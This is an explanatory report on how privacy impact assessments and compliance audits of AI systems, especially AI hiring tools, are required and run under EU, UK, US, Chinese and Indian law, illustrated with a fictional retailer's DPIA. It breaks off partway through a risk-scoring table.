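# Privacy risk assessments and compliance audits for AI systems: how they are run and whether they change outcomes

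## What privacy assessments and compliance audits are meant to do

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a written review of a project's privacy risks that an organisation completes before the project starts. In a compliance audit, someone other than the team that runs an existing system or programme checks it against stated criteria. The law often requires organisations to write a PIA if they use artificial intelligence (AI) to process information about people, and regulators may audit them afterwards.

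### A hiring tool before launch and a year later

Suppose a retail chain plans to screen job applications with an AI tool that a supplier runs on its own servers. The tool scores each applicant based on their CV and a few written answers, and recruiters review the highest-scoring applicants first.

Before launch, the people who write the assessment ask what data the tool needs, such as whether the score depends on a full career history or only the last ten years. They ask whether the chain could handle its applications in a less intrusive way, whether the supplier will keep the applications and train its next model on them, and whether the software guesses an applicant's sex or ethnic origin. They also ask what applicants will learn about the scoring and who will review a rejection when someone objects. They propose a safeguard for each risk and record the residual risk, which is the risk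 left after the planned safeguards are in place.

A year later, an auditor gathers evidence by comparing the promised deletion date with the oldest record in the database, reading the supplier's contract, and asking recruiters what they do with low scores. She also checks whether anyone revised the assessment when the supplier changed the model.

Some differences between a company's written policies and its practice show up only in this sort of checking. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited suppliers of AI hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. Its auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and reviewed design documents and system specifications. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes one supplier whose published policy was to keep profiles of potential candidates for one year.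 But the year restarted whenever new information was added to a profile, so the supplier kept most of its database indefinitely.

### Who is responsible for what

Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable living person. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a CV with a code number in place of the name is still personal data if someone could use additional information to link it back to the applicant. Information falls outside the definition only if no one can identify the person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to defend the existing definition in negotiations over amendments to the GDPR.

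The retail chain is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor acts on the controller's behalf, and the supplier is a processor while it scores applications on the chain's instructions. If the supplier also uses those applications to improve a central model provided to all its customers, it becomes the controller for that training. The ICO found that several suppliers had wrongly classed themselves as processors, and that some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to their customers. The data protection officer (DPO) advises a controller on data protection law.

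PIA is the older, more general term, and the one used in US federal law. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the form of PIA that Article 35 of the GDPR requires when a controller's plans for personal data probably pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must consult its DPO, if it has one, when carrying out a DPIA. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers more rights than privacy, and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires it of some users of high-risk AI. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private retailer that uses hiring software would normally be exempt, even though such software counts as high-risk. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 because the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 2026, postponed the high-risk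 rules. An organisation whose DPIA already covers part of what a FRIA requires can build on that DPIA.

### How an assessment differs from an audit

| | Assessment | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before launch, with revisions when the system changes | After launch |
| Who does it | The controller, often through the project team, with the DPO's advice | Someone outside the team: internal auditors, an outside firm or a regulator |
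| Criteria | Likely harm to people, less intrusive alternatives, and the law | Stated criteria, such as a statute, a standard, a regulator's order or the organisation's own policy |
| Who sees the result | Often only the controller, and the regulator on request | The organisation and whoever ordered the audit; sometimes the public, in summary |

The difference in criteria has the largest consequences. Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, holds in *Privacy impact assessment* (2009), a history of the method, that a proper PIA measures a project against people's needs and aspirations and public policy as well as the law, and considers the interests of the people the project affects. David Flaherty, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, likewise wrote in *Privacy Impact Assessments* (2000) that the assessment can address "not only the legal, but the moral and ethical, issues"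 of a proposal. On this view, assessors can conclude that a project should not exist. A system that meets every legal requirement can still be a bad idea, but an auditor working from a list of those requirements usually has no occasion to say so.

Many documents called assessments would not satisfy Clarke. Some are legal checklists. Others may describe a tool accurately but are written too late to have much influence on it. The ICO found that most suppliers had completed a DPIA before their tool handled personal data, but some had written theirs afterwards or just before the audit, and some DPIAs were undated.

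### What AI adds to ordinary data processing

A conventional applicant database stores applications for recruiters to read, but an AI supplier can also use them to train and test its software. Almost all the suppliers the ICO audited had done this with candidate information they already held from recruiters, usually after removing or disguising identities. Many could not show that this reuse was compatible with the purpose they had first collected the information for.

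Training can also leave traces of individual records in the model. Researchers have extracted passages of training text from language models, and they use a test called membership inference to estimate whether a given record was in a model's training data. An employer that deletes a job application from its database may therefore still have traces of it in a model trained on it. The ICO's audits left out generative AI, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

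Several suppliers also predicted applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from the name alone, and stored the predictions. Most did this to check their tools for bias, but the method worked only for broad categories, such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and the suppliers generally could not show that it was accurate enough to catch bias. Applicants often did not know about it. The law gives data on ethnic origin extra protection, even when it is inferred, and the suppliers did not always treat their predictions accordingly. One firm let recruiters filter candidates by the inferred traits.

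An AI tool also changes after launch. A supplier may retrain the model or alter the scoring, and the assessment then describes an older version. One supplier of game-based tests had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

The employer may be responsible for software it cannot inspect, since the supplier holds the training data, test results and design documents. The ICO urged suppliers to give recruiters the technical information they need for their own DPIAs free of charge, because a fee might deter them. When knowledge is divided in this way, applicants may have nobody to ask. One supplier's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the supplier's.

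### Where the method came from

Clarke traces the PIA to the technology assessments that an office of the US Congress produced from 1972 and the environmental impact statements that the United States required for major projects from 1970. In 1973 a US government advisory committee wanted the designers of any new personal data system to ask how they might achieve its purposes without collecting the data. A 1990 Australian law on matching records between agencies required a written justification, including the alternatives considered and the reasons for rejecting them. The method took its present shape soon afterwards. New Zealand's deputy privacy commissioner, Blair Stewart, published two of the earliest formal papers on it in 1996, and by June 1998 Ontario's government required a completed PIA for Cabinet approval of information technology projects. The US tax agency issued guidance in December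 1996, and the federal E-Government Act of 2002 spread the practice. Clarke, who advocates the broad form, dismisses the American versions as legal checklists and notes that the tax agency's guidelines refer to the "completion" of a PIA rather than its "conduct".

A 1995 European directive required member states to have risky processing examined before it began. About 17 of them put this "prior checking" into law, with patchy coverage. The GDPR, in effect since May 2018, made controllers themselves responsible for the examination and made the DPIA compulsory for high-risk processing. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports that research and practice then grew rapidly, but that robust evidence of tangible benefits is still scarce. Methods still vary. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the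 EU's national regulators, adopted a common template for consultation, but controllers may keep their own method of analysis (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026).

### How a review could change what happens

Environmental impact statements gave reason to doubt privacy assessments from the start. Clarke writes that people who lived near major projects grew cynical about these statements because a law that requires only a statement leaves many ways to approve a harmful project. For an assessment to have an effect, something has to happen after it is written, and there are four main possibilities.

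An assessment can lead someone to stop a project, if that person has the power to refuse it, such as a senior manager or, in Ontario's scheme, the Cabinet. Under the GDPR, a controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing data if the residual risk is high. Stopping a project early also costs less than dismantling it later. In 2000 a Canadian federal department dismantled a large labour-force database after public complaints, at a cost of millions of dollars, which pushed the federal government towards privacy impact assessments.

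More often, the project probably goes ahead in a different form. One supplier in the ICO's audits worked out the minimum personal information each part of its tool needed, and so collected no more than ten years of job experience. Changes like this depend on timing, because a team can drop a data field from a plan far more easily than from a model it has already trained.

When an organisation discloses an assessment, applicants, journalists, trade unions or corporate customers may object to what they read, and the organisation may change its plans because it expects objections. British Columbia has kept a database of PIA summaries since the late 1990s. An assessment that stays in a company's files cannot have this effect unless a regulator asks for it.

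The assessment may also serve as evidence. A controller that has recorded a risk cannot easily claim later that it did not know about it, and a regulator can compare the recorded safeguards with those actually in place. The ICO checked one supplier's practice against the main design decisions set out in its DPIA and found that in some cases the firm had not followed them. The prospect of liability can make an organisation more careful, but it also gives lawyers a motive to keep the assessment vague.

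### Three results to keep apart

A claim that assessments or audits "work" may mean one of three things. Completion means that the document exists or the auditors have delivered their report. Design change means that the system differs from what it would otherwise have been, for example by collecting less data, deleting it sooner or no longer inferring ethnicity. Effect on people means that applicants are better off, perhaps because fewer of their records leak or because someone corrects an unfair rejection. Completion is easy to count, but showing a design change requires knowing what the organisation had planned before the review, and showing an effect on people requires data about them.

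The ICO's auditors made 296 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%. The suppliers also rated the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping them to mitigate privacy risks. These figures measure intentions and opinions. The ICO later reviewed evidence of progress from certain suppliers with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. This is some evidence of design changes, but it does not show that the changes were completed. The ICO reported no measurements of how applicants fared.

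Outcomes for applicants also depend on employers, whom those audits did not cover. The tools were meant to support human recruiters, not to make decisions on their own. In March 2026 the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers had volunteered the information, and the ICO did not present the exercise as an audit or as a follow-up to the earlier one, so the findings don't establish whether the audits failed. They do point to a gap in supplier audits, because even if a supplier carries out every recommendation, an employer can still use the scores to reject people whose applications nobody has read.

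## When the law requires an assessment or an audit

The retail chain's duty to assess its hiring tool depends on where it recruits. In the EU, it almost certainly must write a DPIA. In California, it needs a risk assessment if the tool effectively makes the decisions. In Virginia, it needs none, because the state's privacy law does not cover job applicants.

Under most of these laws, the organisation that writes the assessment keeps it, and the regulator sees it only on request. Fewer laws require an audit, and China and India have two of the broadest audit requirements.

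| Duty | Who must act | Deadline | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR: DPIA | Any controller whose processing is likely to create a high risk | Before processing starts | The controller, and the regulator on request or if residual risk stays high | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU, AI Act: FRIA | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | A national authority receives the results | Each member state decides |
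| California: risk assessment | Businesses above a size threshold that, for example, sell personal data or automate important decisions | Before processing starts, or 31 December 2027 for older processing | The state receives summary information, and the full report on request | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional |
| California: cybersecurity audit | Businesses that handle large amounts of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling it | First certification in April 2028, 2029 or 2030, depending on revenue | The business; the state receives a certification | As above |
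| US federal: PIA | Agencies that build or buy systems holding identifiable information | Before they build or buy | The public, where practicable | None |
| US federal: AI impact assessment | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Before use, or April 2026 for existing uses | The agency, and the White House budget office on request | The agency must stop using the AI |
| China: compliance audit | All companies that handle personal data | At least every two years above 10 million people | The company, and the regulator if it ordered the audit | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |
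| India: DPIA and audit | Companies that the government designates | Every 12 months, from May 2027 | A national board receives the main findings | 1.5 billion rupees |

### The GDPR's test of high risk

Under Article 35(1) of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing starts. Using new technology makes a high risk more likely. One DPIA can cover several similar processing operations.

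Article 35(3) always requires a DPIA in three situations. The first is when a controller evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and uses the results to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The second is when it processes criminal records or specially protected data, such as health records, on a large scale. The third is when it systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

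Elsewhere, controllers have to judge the risk for themselves. In 2017 the EU's national regulators published guidelines with nine criteria for doing so, and the EDPB endorsed them the following year:

- evaluation or scoring of people, including predictions about them
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- processing on a large scale
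- matching or combining datasets
- data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
- innovative use of technology
- processing that can keep people from exercising a right or from using a service or contract

Processing that meets two criteria usually requires a DPIA, and sometimes one criterion is enough. If a controller's processing meets two but the controller considers the risk low, it should record its reasons for not carrying out a DPIA. The hiring tool meets at least two because it scores people and applies new technology, and a large chain would probably process enough applications to meet the scale criterion too. In an example from the guidelines, an online magazine that emails the same daily digest to all its subscribers would not normally need a DPIA, even though it may handle many addresses.

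Each national regulator also publishes a list of the kinds of processing that always need a DPIA in its country. Processing governed by a specific law is exempt if legislators already assessed the impact when they adopted that law. This exemption mainly benefits public bodies.

Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess its necessity and proportionality, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures the controller will take against those risks. To assess necessity and proportionality, the controller tests whether the purpose could be met with less intrusion and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains. The controller must also review the DPIA when the risk changes.

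The GDPR does not require controllers to publish a DPIA or routinely file it with the regulator. The regulator can demand it at any time, but Article 36 requires prior consultation with the regulator only if the residual risk is high. If the regulator then thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend the deadline by six weeks for complex cases and pause it while waiting for information. It can also ban the processing. The controller rates the residual risk itself, so it does not have to consult the regulator if it rates that risk as medium.

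A controller that skips a required DPIA, carries it out badly or fails to consult risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, such as processing data without a legal basis. The UK kept this structure after leaving the EU, with maximums of £8.7 million or 2% and £17.5 million or 4%.

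The GDPR does not generally require organisations to commission audits. Regulators may audit any controller or processor, and a processor must let the controller audit it. The processor must also help the controller with its DPIA, so the retail chain can already demand some information from its supplier. But this duty depends partly on what information the processor has, and lawyers can argue about how far it covers a supplier's training data and test results.

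### What the AI Act adds

Article 26(9) of the AI Act should strengthen that chain by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to draw on the provider's instructions when they write a DPIA. Providers will have to cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks in those instructions. The article does not create a new assessment, but it addresses the problem the ICO found in its audits, where employers were responsible for tools they could not inspect.

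Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm those groups could suffer. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Systems for managing critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are exempt. An organisation may reuse an earlier FRIA for a similar case or rely on one from the provider, but must update any part that is out of date.

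Unlike with a DPIA, the organisation must report the results of a FRIA to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act, by submitting a completed questionnaire. The requirement is weak on penalties, because Article 99's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover cover breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, which requires the FRIA. Each member state therefore decides the penalty for skipping a FRIA, and may also decide whether to fine public bodies at all.

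None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses of AI that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one reason was that the technical standards for high-risk AI were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time. She considers the act's demands on high-risk AI excessive, but supporters of those demands could make the same complaint about the delay. Systems already on the market when the rules start will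 mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

### Where the GDPR amendments stand

A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. It would keep the duty to carry out a DPIA but replace the national lists with two EU lists, one of processing that needs a DPIA and one of processing that does not. It would also introduce a common template and method. The lists, template and method would be reviewed at least every three years.

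The dispute is mainly about who controls the lists. The Commission wanted the EDPB to draft them and the Commission to revise them if needed and adopt them. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed common lists but wanted the EDPB to have the final say, the legal news site Lexgo reports. A June 2026 draft of the governments' position, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), moved toward the authorities' view. It would have the EDPB establish and publish the lists, and the Commission could only choose to make the template binding.

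The governments settled their position in October, but White notes that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its own. Parliament's talks have stalled. *Digital Omnibus*, published in December 2026 by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes this to divisions within the EPP, the largest political group. For now, Article 35 applies unchanged.

### California: what a business files and what it keeps

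California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue and to smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. Unlike most state privacy laws, they also protect employees and job applicants.

The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, list the activities that require a risk assessment. A business needs one before it:

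- sells personal information or shares it for targeted advertising
- processes sensitive personal information, with narrow exceptions for employers
- uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan, housing, education or healthcare
- infers traits such as performance or reliability from systematic observation of workers, students or applicants
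- infers such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic
- trains certain technologies on personal information, including tools for significant decisions and facial recognition

The third item is narrower than it looks because software counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A tool falls outside the definition if a recruiter knows how to interpret its score, considers the score together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. The retail chain could therefore argue that it needs no assessment because its recruiters decide. But that argument fails for low-scoring applicants if recruiters never open their applications. The ICO suspected many British employers of relying on automated decisions in this way, so a regulator would have reason to check.

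The agency, which now shortens its name to CalPrivacy, summarises the contents of an assessment in *Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*. The business must identify the purpose of the processing, the information and operations involved, the benefits, the negative impacts and the safeguards against them. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. An earlier draft would have banned such processing, but the agency dropped the ban. The assessment rule alone therefore does not require a business to stop if it concludes that the risks are greater, though that conclusion is awkward evidence against it.

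The business has until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. It must keep the assessment for at least five years after finishing it, and longer if the processing is still going on, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). A business can reuse a DPIA written for the GDPR if it adds whatever else California requires.

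The business must make its first filing by 1 April 2028, for assessments from 2026 and 2027. Later filings are due each 1 April for the year before. The business submits information about its assessments but not the assessments themselves, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). The filing includes a contact person, the period covered, the categories of personal information involved, and the number of assessments, in total and for each kind of activity. An executive attests that the business carried out the assessments. The business has to share its description of the risks, its safeguards and its reasoning only if the agency or the state's attorney general requests the full report, which it must then supply within 30 days.

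The annual filings will give California a count of completed documents that no EU regulator has, since controllers in the EU file nothing. The filings will not show whether any business changed a system as a result, so the agency would have to request reports and compare them with what businesses actually do.

Rules on the automated decisions themselves apply from 1 January 2027. A business must tell people before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about them, explain on request how it reached the decision, and let them opt out. In some cases it doesn't have to offer the opt-out, for example if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

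California also requires annual cybersecurity audits. They cover businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover those above the revenue threshold that process the data of at least 250,000 people or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 people. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the security programme. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* sets the first certification dates by annual revenue:

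- above $100 million: 1 April 2028
- $50 million to $100 million: 1 April 2029
- below $50 million: 1 April 2030

Again, the state receives the certification, while the business keeps the audit report for at least five years. These audits examine security measures such as encryption and access controls, so an auditor could certify that a company stores its applicant scores safely without asking whether it should score applicants at all.

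Each violation of any of these rules carries a penalty of up to $2,663, or up to $7,988 if it is intentional or involves the data of children under 16. Penalties can add up because a single practice may violate the rights of thousands of people.

### US federal agencies

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to conduct a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information in identifiable form. An agency also needs a PIA before it starts collecting such information electronically from ten or more members of the public. The PIA must state what information the agency collects and why, how it will use, share and secure the information, and what opportunity people have to consent. The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews it. National security systems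 are exempt.

Congress went further than the EU on publication. The agency must make the PIA public if practicable, though it can withhold sensitive or classified material. But the act contains no penalty, and outsiders have struggled to enforce it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued over missing PIAs and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2017 and 2019. In the first case, the judges reasoned that Congress wrote section 208 to protect individuals' privacy, not to give the public a right to information, so a group that only wanted to read a PIA had suffered no injury the law was meant to prevent.

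In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, added duties for AI in its memo M-25-21. The memo defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and cost. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing.

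Agencies had until April 2026 to bring existing uses into compliance. The memo requires them to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, which is a stronger sanction on paper than section 208 has ever had. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary of each, but it does not have to publish the impact assessment.

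### Other US states

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most of them, with exceptions including Utah and Iowa, require an assessment for targeted advertising, selling personal data, processing sensitive data and some kinds of profiling. Outside California, these laws generally exclude people acting as employees or job applicants, so they do not cover hiring tools. The state's attorney general can request an assessment, which typically stays confidential.

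Colorado has unusually detailed rules. The ANA's *Data Risk Assessments* (2024), from a US advertisers' association, reproduces the state's requirement that an assessment be a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" of the risks. That wording gives the attorney general grounds to reject a document that a company filled in mechanically. The requirement depends on the state's power to make companies state their opinions, which one federal appeals court has limited.

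### The free-speech limit: NetChoice v. Bonta

In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which covered online services that children are likely to use and required companies to write a DPIA before offering one. Companies had to assess, among other things, whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content, and then draw up a timed plan to reduce or eliminate each risk. The attorney general could obtain the document within five business days. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

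The state replied that the law regulated how companies handle data and design products, not what they or their users say. It added that the reports were confidential and went only to the government, and that companies routinely disclose information to regulators.

In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the DPIA requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court found that the requirement compelled speech, even if only an official read it, because a company had to form and express an opinion on the controversial question of what content might harm children. Because the company then had to reduce the risk, the court also found that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which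 a law must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. The requirement failed because the state had alternatives, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and educating parents.

The judges did not condemn privacy assessments in general. They contrasted the law with rules that make companies report plain facts, such as how many privacy requests they received. They also indicated that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable, since they objected to this one because the risk it covered was exposure to speech the state disfavoured. California's 2026 risk assessments cover privacy rather than content, so they look legally safer, though companies must still weigh benefits against harms in writing.

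Later rulings did not revive the requirement. In September 2024, the same court decided in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In March 2025, the district court blocked the entire children's law a second time, and the state appealed. NetChoice has also challenged a similar Maryland law that requires assessments.

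This reasoning favours the narrow kind of assessment that Clarke dismisses as a legal checklist. A list of data fields and retention periods is factual and hard to attack as compelled speech. A judgement about whether a project is good for the people it affects is more useful, but a US law that requires one is more open to constitutional challenge.

### Compulsory audits in China and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires all companies that handle personal information to audit their compliance regularly. Under the Measures for the Administration of Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits, in force since 1 May 2025, a company that handles the information of more than 10 million people must complete an audit at least once every two years. Other companies choose a reasonable interval. Companies can use their own staff or hire a professional firm, and they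 do not have to file the results of these routine audits.

Regulators can also order an audit by an outside firm if they find serious risks, if the processing may infringe the rights of many people, or if a security incident affects the information of more than 1 million people or the sensitive information of more than 100,000. The company must pay for the audit, submit the report and correct the problems. It must then report on the corrections within 15 working days of finishing them. The same firm may not audit the same company more than three times in a row.

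An annex lists the points for the auditor to check. For automated decisions, these include whether the company carried out the impact assessment that Chinese law requires beforehand. The GDPR leaves this check to regulators and to companies' own initiative. In serious cases, the 2021 law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

India requires both an assessment and an audit, but from a smaller group of companies. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the government can designate a controller as a "significant data fiduciary", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of its data and the risk to people's rights. The company must then appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent data auditor.

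The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules of 2025 require a designated company to carry out a DPIA and an audit once every 12 months. Whoever carries them out must send the significant findings to the Data Protection Board, which enforces the act. The company must also check that its technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rules were published in November 2025, and these duties are set to begin in May 2027. A company that breaches them faces a penalty of up to 1.5 billion rupees, about $17 million. Companies that the government has not designated do not have to carry out a DPIA or an audit, even if they use AI to score job applicants.

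## How an assessment is carried out and how its risks are scored

The GDPR does not prescribe a format for DPIAs. The EU's regulators want to give controllers a common one through the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), which the board adopted on 10 March 2026 and left open for comment until 9 June. The EDPB announced that national regulators will then either make the template their only form or bring their own forms into line with it. The board does not appear to have published a final version yet, and it encourages organisations to use the draft for now.

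The retail chain's hiring tool illustrates what each part of the form involves. The chain and all its figures are fictional. The chain expects 40,000 applications a year for jobs in its shops, and the supplier's software scores each one from 0 to 100.

### Deciding whether to assess and what to cover

The chain's human resources (HR) team starts with a short project description and a page of tick-boxes. Some boxes cover the three situations in which the GDPR always requires a DPIA, duties under national law, and the nine criteria from the 2017 guidelines. Others cover voluntary reasons, such as a recommendation from the DPO, and existing systems whose risks have changed.

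Besides scoring, large scale and new technology, the chain should probably tick the box for vulnerable people. The EDPB counts people as vulnerable here when an imbalance of power makes it hard for them to refuse or object, and someone who needs a job can hardly refuse the employer's software.

The hiring system probably makes automated decisions, although HR will want to leave the box for them empty. If the recruiters have 500 hours a year for 40,000 applications, they have 45 seconds for each on average, and they will probably never open many of the low-scoring ones.

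At the end of this step, the chain has a record of why it is doing a DPIA, who is on the team, when it plans to launch, and what the assessment leaves out and why. The form has separate fields for the date the team finished and the date a senior official approved the result. A regulator can compare those dates with the launch date to see whether the assessment came first. The ICO could not do this with the undated DPIAs it found. The scope is the easiest thing to get wrong. If the chain leaves out the supplier's model training because it considers that the supplier's business, no later step will cover it.

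### Describing the data

To describe the processing, the team needs the supplier's technical documents, the draft contract and an hour or two with the engineers. The team lists each item of data and each purpose, then follows the data through collection, use, storage, sharing and deletion, ideally with a diagram. It also lists the servers, software, staff and contracts that the processing depends on. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026) lets controllers group minor components, but they should include anything whose failure could plausibly harm people.

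In the chain's case, applications go from its website to the supplier's server, where the model scores them, and the scores appear on the recruiters' screens. The supplier also makes a nightly backup, which it keeps for 90 days, and copies applications into a training set. A team that works from the sales brochure will miss the backup and the training set, because recruiters never see either. The chain has to record any reuse of the data and the conditions on that reuse, so it must decide whether the supplier may train on the applications. It forbids this in the contract.

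Next, the team names a legal basis for each purpose. For each item of data, it explains why the tool needs it, who receives it and how long they keep it. The team drops dates of birth and photographs because nobody can say why the tool needs them. It keeps home addresses because the chain wants to match people with nearby shops.

The team also lists its safeguards and marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures that work in the live system, with evidence to show it. Before launch, few measures can meet that standard except controls the supplier already runs for other customers. If the team marks every safeguard in a new DPIA as implemented, it has probably mistaken a policy for a working control.

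### Testing necessity and proportionality

For the necessity test, the EDPB asks controllers for evidence that the processing works and that no less intrusive option would suffice, including what alternatives they considered.

The chain could run a small trial on 1,000 old applications, from which its recruiters had invited 100 people to interview. Suppose the AI tool ranks 82 of those 100 in its top 200, while a simple rule that uses only availability and years of shop work ranks 74 of them in its top 200. The team would then have to justify collecting everyone's CV and written answers to find eight more of the 100 people invited. The trial also treats the recruiters' past choices as correct, so if the recruiters were prejudiced, the tool would score higher for copying their prejudice.

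Processing that fails the necessity test cannot be proportionate. If it passes, the team weighs its benefits against its effects on people's rights. The form mentions benefits to the people concerned and to society, while the explainer also includes benefits to the organisation. This difference matters for a hiring tool, which mainly saves recruiters time. Applicants might get a faster answer, but the team should not have to present the recruiters' saved time as a benefit to applicants.

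This step can fail if it comes too late. Once the chain has signed a three-year contract, the team has a strong incentive to compare the tool only with reading 40,000 applications by hand and to leave out the simple rule.

### Listing the risks to applicants

The EDPB wants two lists of risks. The first covers harm that can occur even if everything works as designed. For example, a hiring system may give an applicant a low score because of a gap in her CV from five years spent caring for a parent, and no recruiter reads her application. The second covers errors, accidents and attacks, including at least unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss. For each risk, the team records how it could happen, what would cause it and how it would affect people.

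A team of security specialists will find the second list much easier to fill. Teams can also mistakenly list risks to the company, such as a fine or bad publicity, which don't belong on a list of risks to applicants.

Checklists of threats help teams notice what they would otherwise overlook. Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed one called LINDDUN, whose name comes from the initials of seven kinds of privacy threat. A team takes its data flow diagram and goes through the list at each point:

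- linking: the supplier connects applications that the same person sent to two employers
- identifying: someone works out who wrote a nameless application from an unusual job title
- non-repudiation: an applicant cannot plausibly deny something that the system has recorded about her
- detecting: a manager learns that one of his staff has an application in the system, without seeing what it contains
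- data disclosure: the tool collects, stores or shares more than it needs
- unawareness and unintervenability: applicants do not know about the scoring or cannot do anything about it
- non-compliance: the chain breaks the law or its own policy

The manager in the fourth example is easy to overlook, since most people think of a leak as the loss of a document's contents. But none of the seven examples directly covers an unfair rejection, which may be the worst harm this tool can do to someone.

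### Scoring the risks and adding safeguards

The EDPB notes that controllers often score risks on a scale of two to five levels. They must explain what the levels mean and which risks they will accept. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, uses four levels for both severity and likelihood: negligible, limited, significant and maximum.

In the CNIL's method, severity depends on how hard it would be for people to recover from the harm. A negligible harm wastes some of their time or annoys them, and a limited one brings extra costs or stress that they can overcome. A significant harm, such as losing a job, causes serious difficulties, and a maximum harm is one they may never recover from. Likelihood depends on how weak the system is and how capable the attackers or other causes are. Each risk then goes on a four-by-four grid of severity and likelihood, and risks that are high on both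 need attention first.

Many organisations number the levels and multiply severity by likelihood. Suppose the retail chain does this and bases likelihood on the chance of an event within a year, using invented bands: level 1 is below 1%, level 2 is 1–10%, level 3 is 10–50% and level 4 is above 50%. The chain rates scores of 9 or more as high, 6 and 8 as medium, and anything lower as low.

| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Added safeguard | Residual score |
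|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters reject good applicants without opening their applications | 4 × 3 = 12 | Recruiters must open each application before they reject it, and the software logs whether they do | 2 × 3 = 6 |
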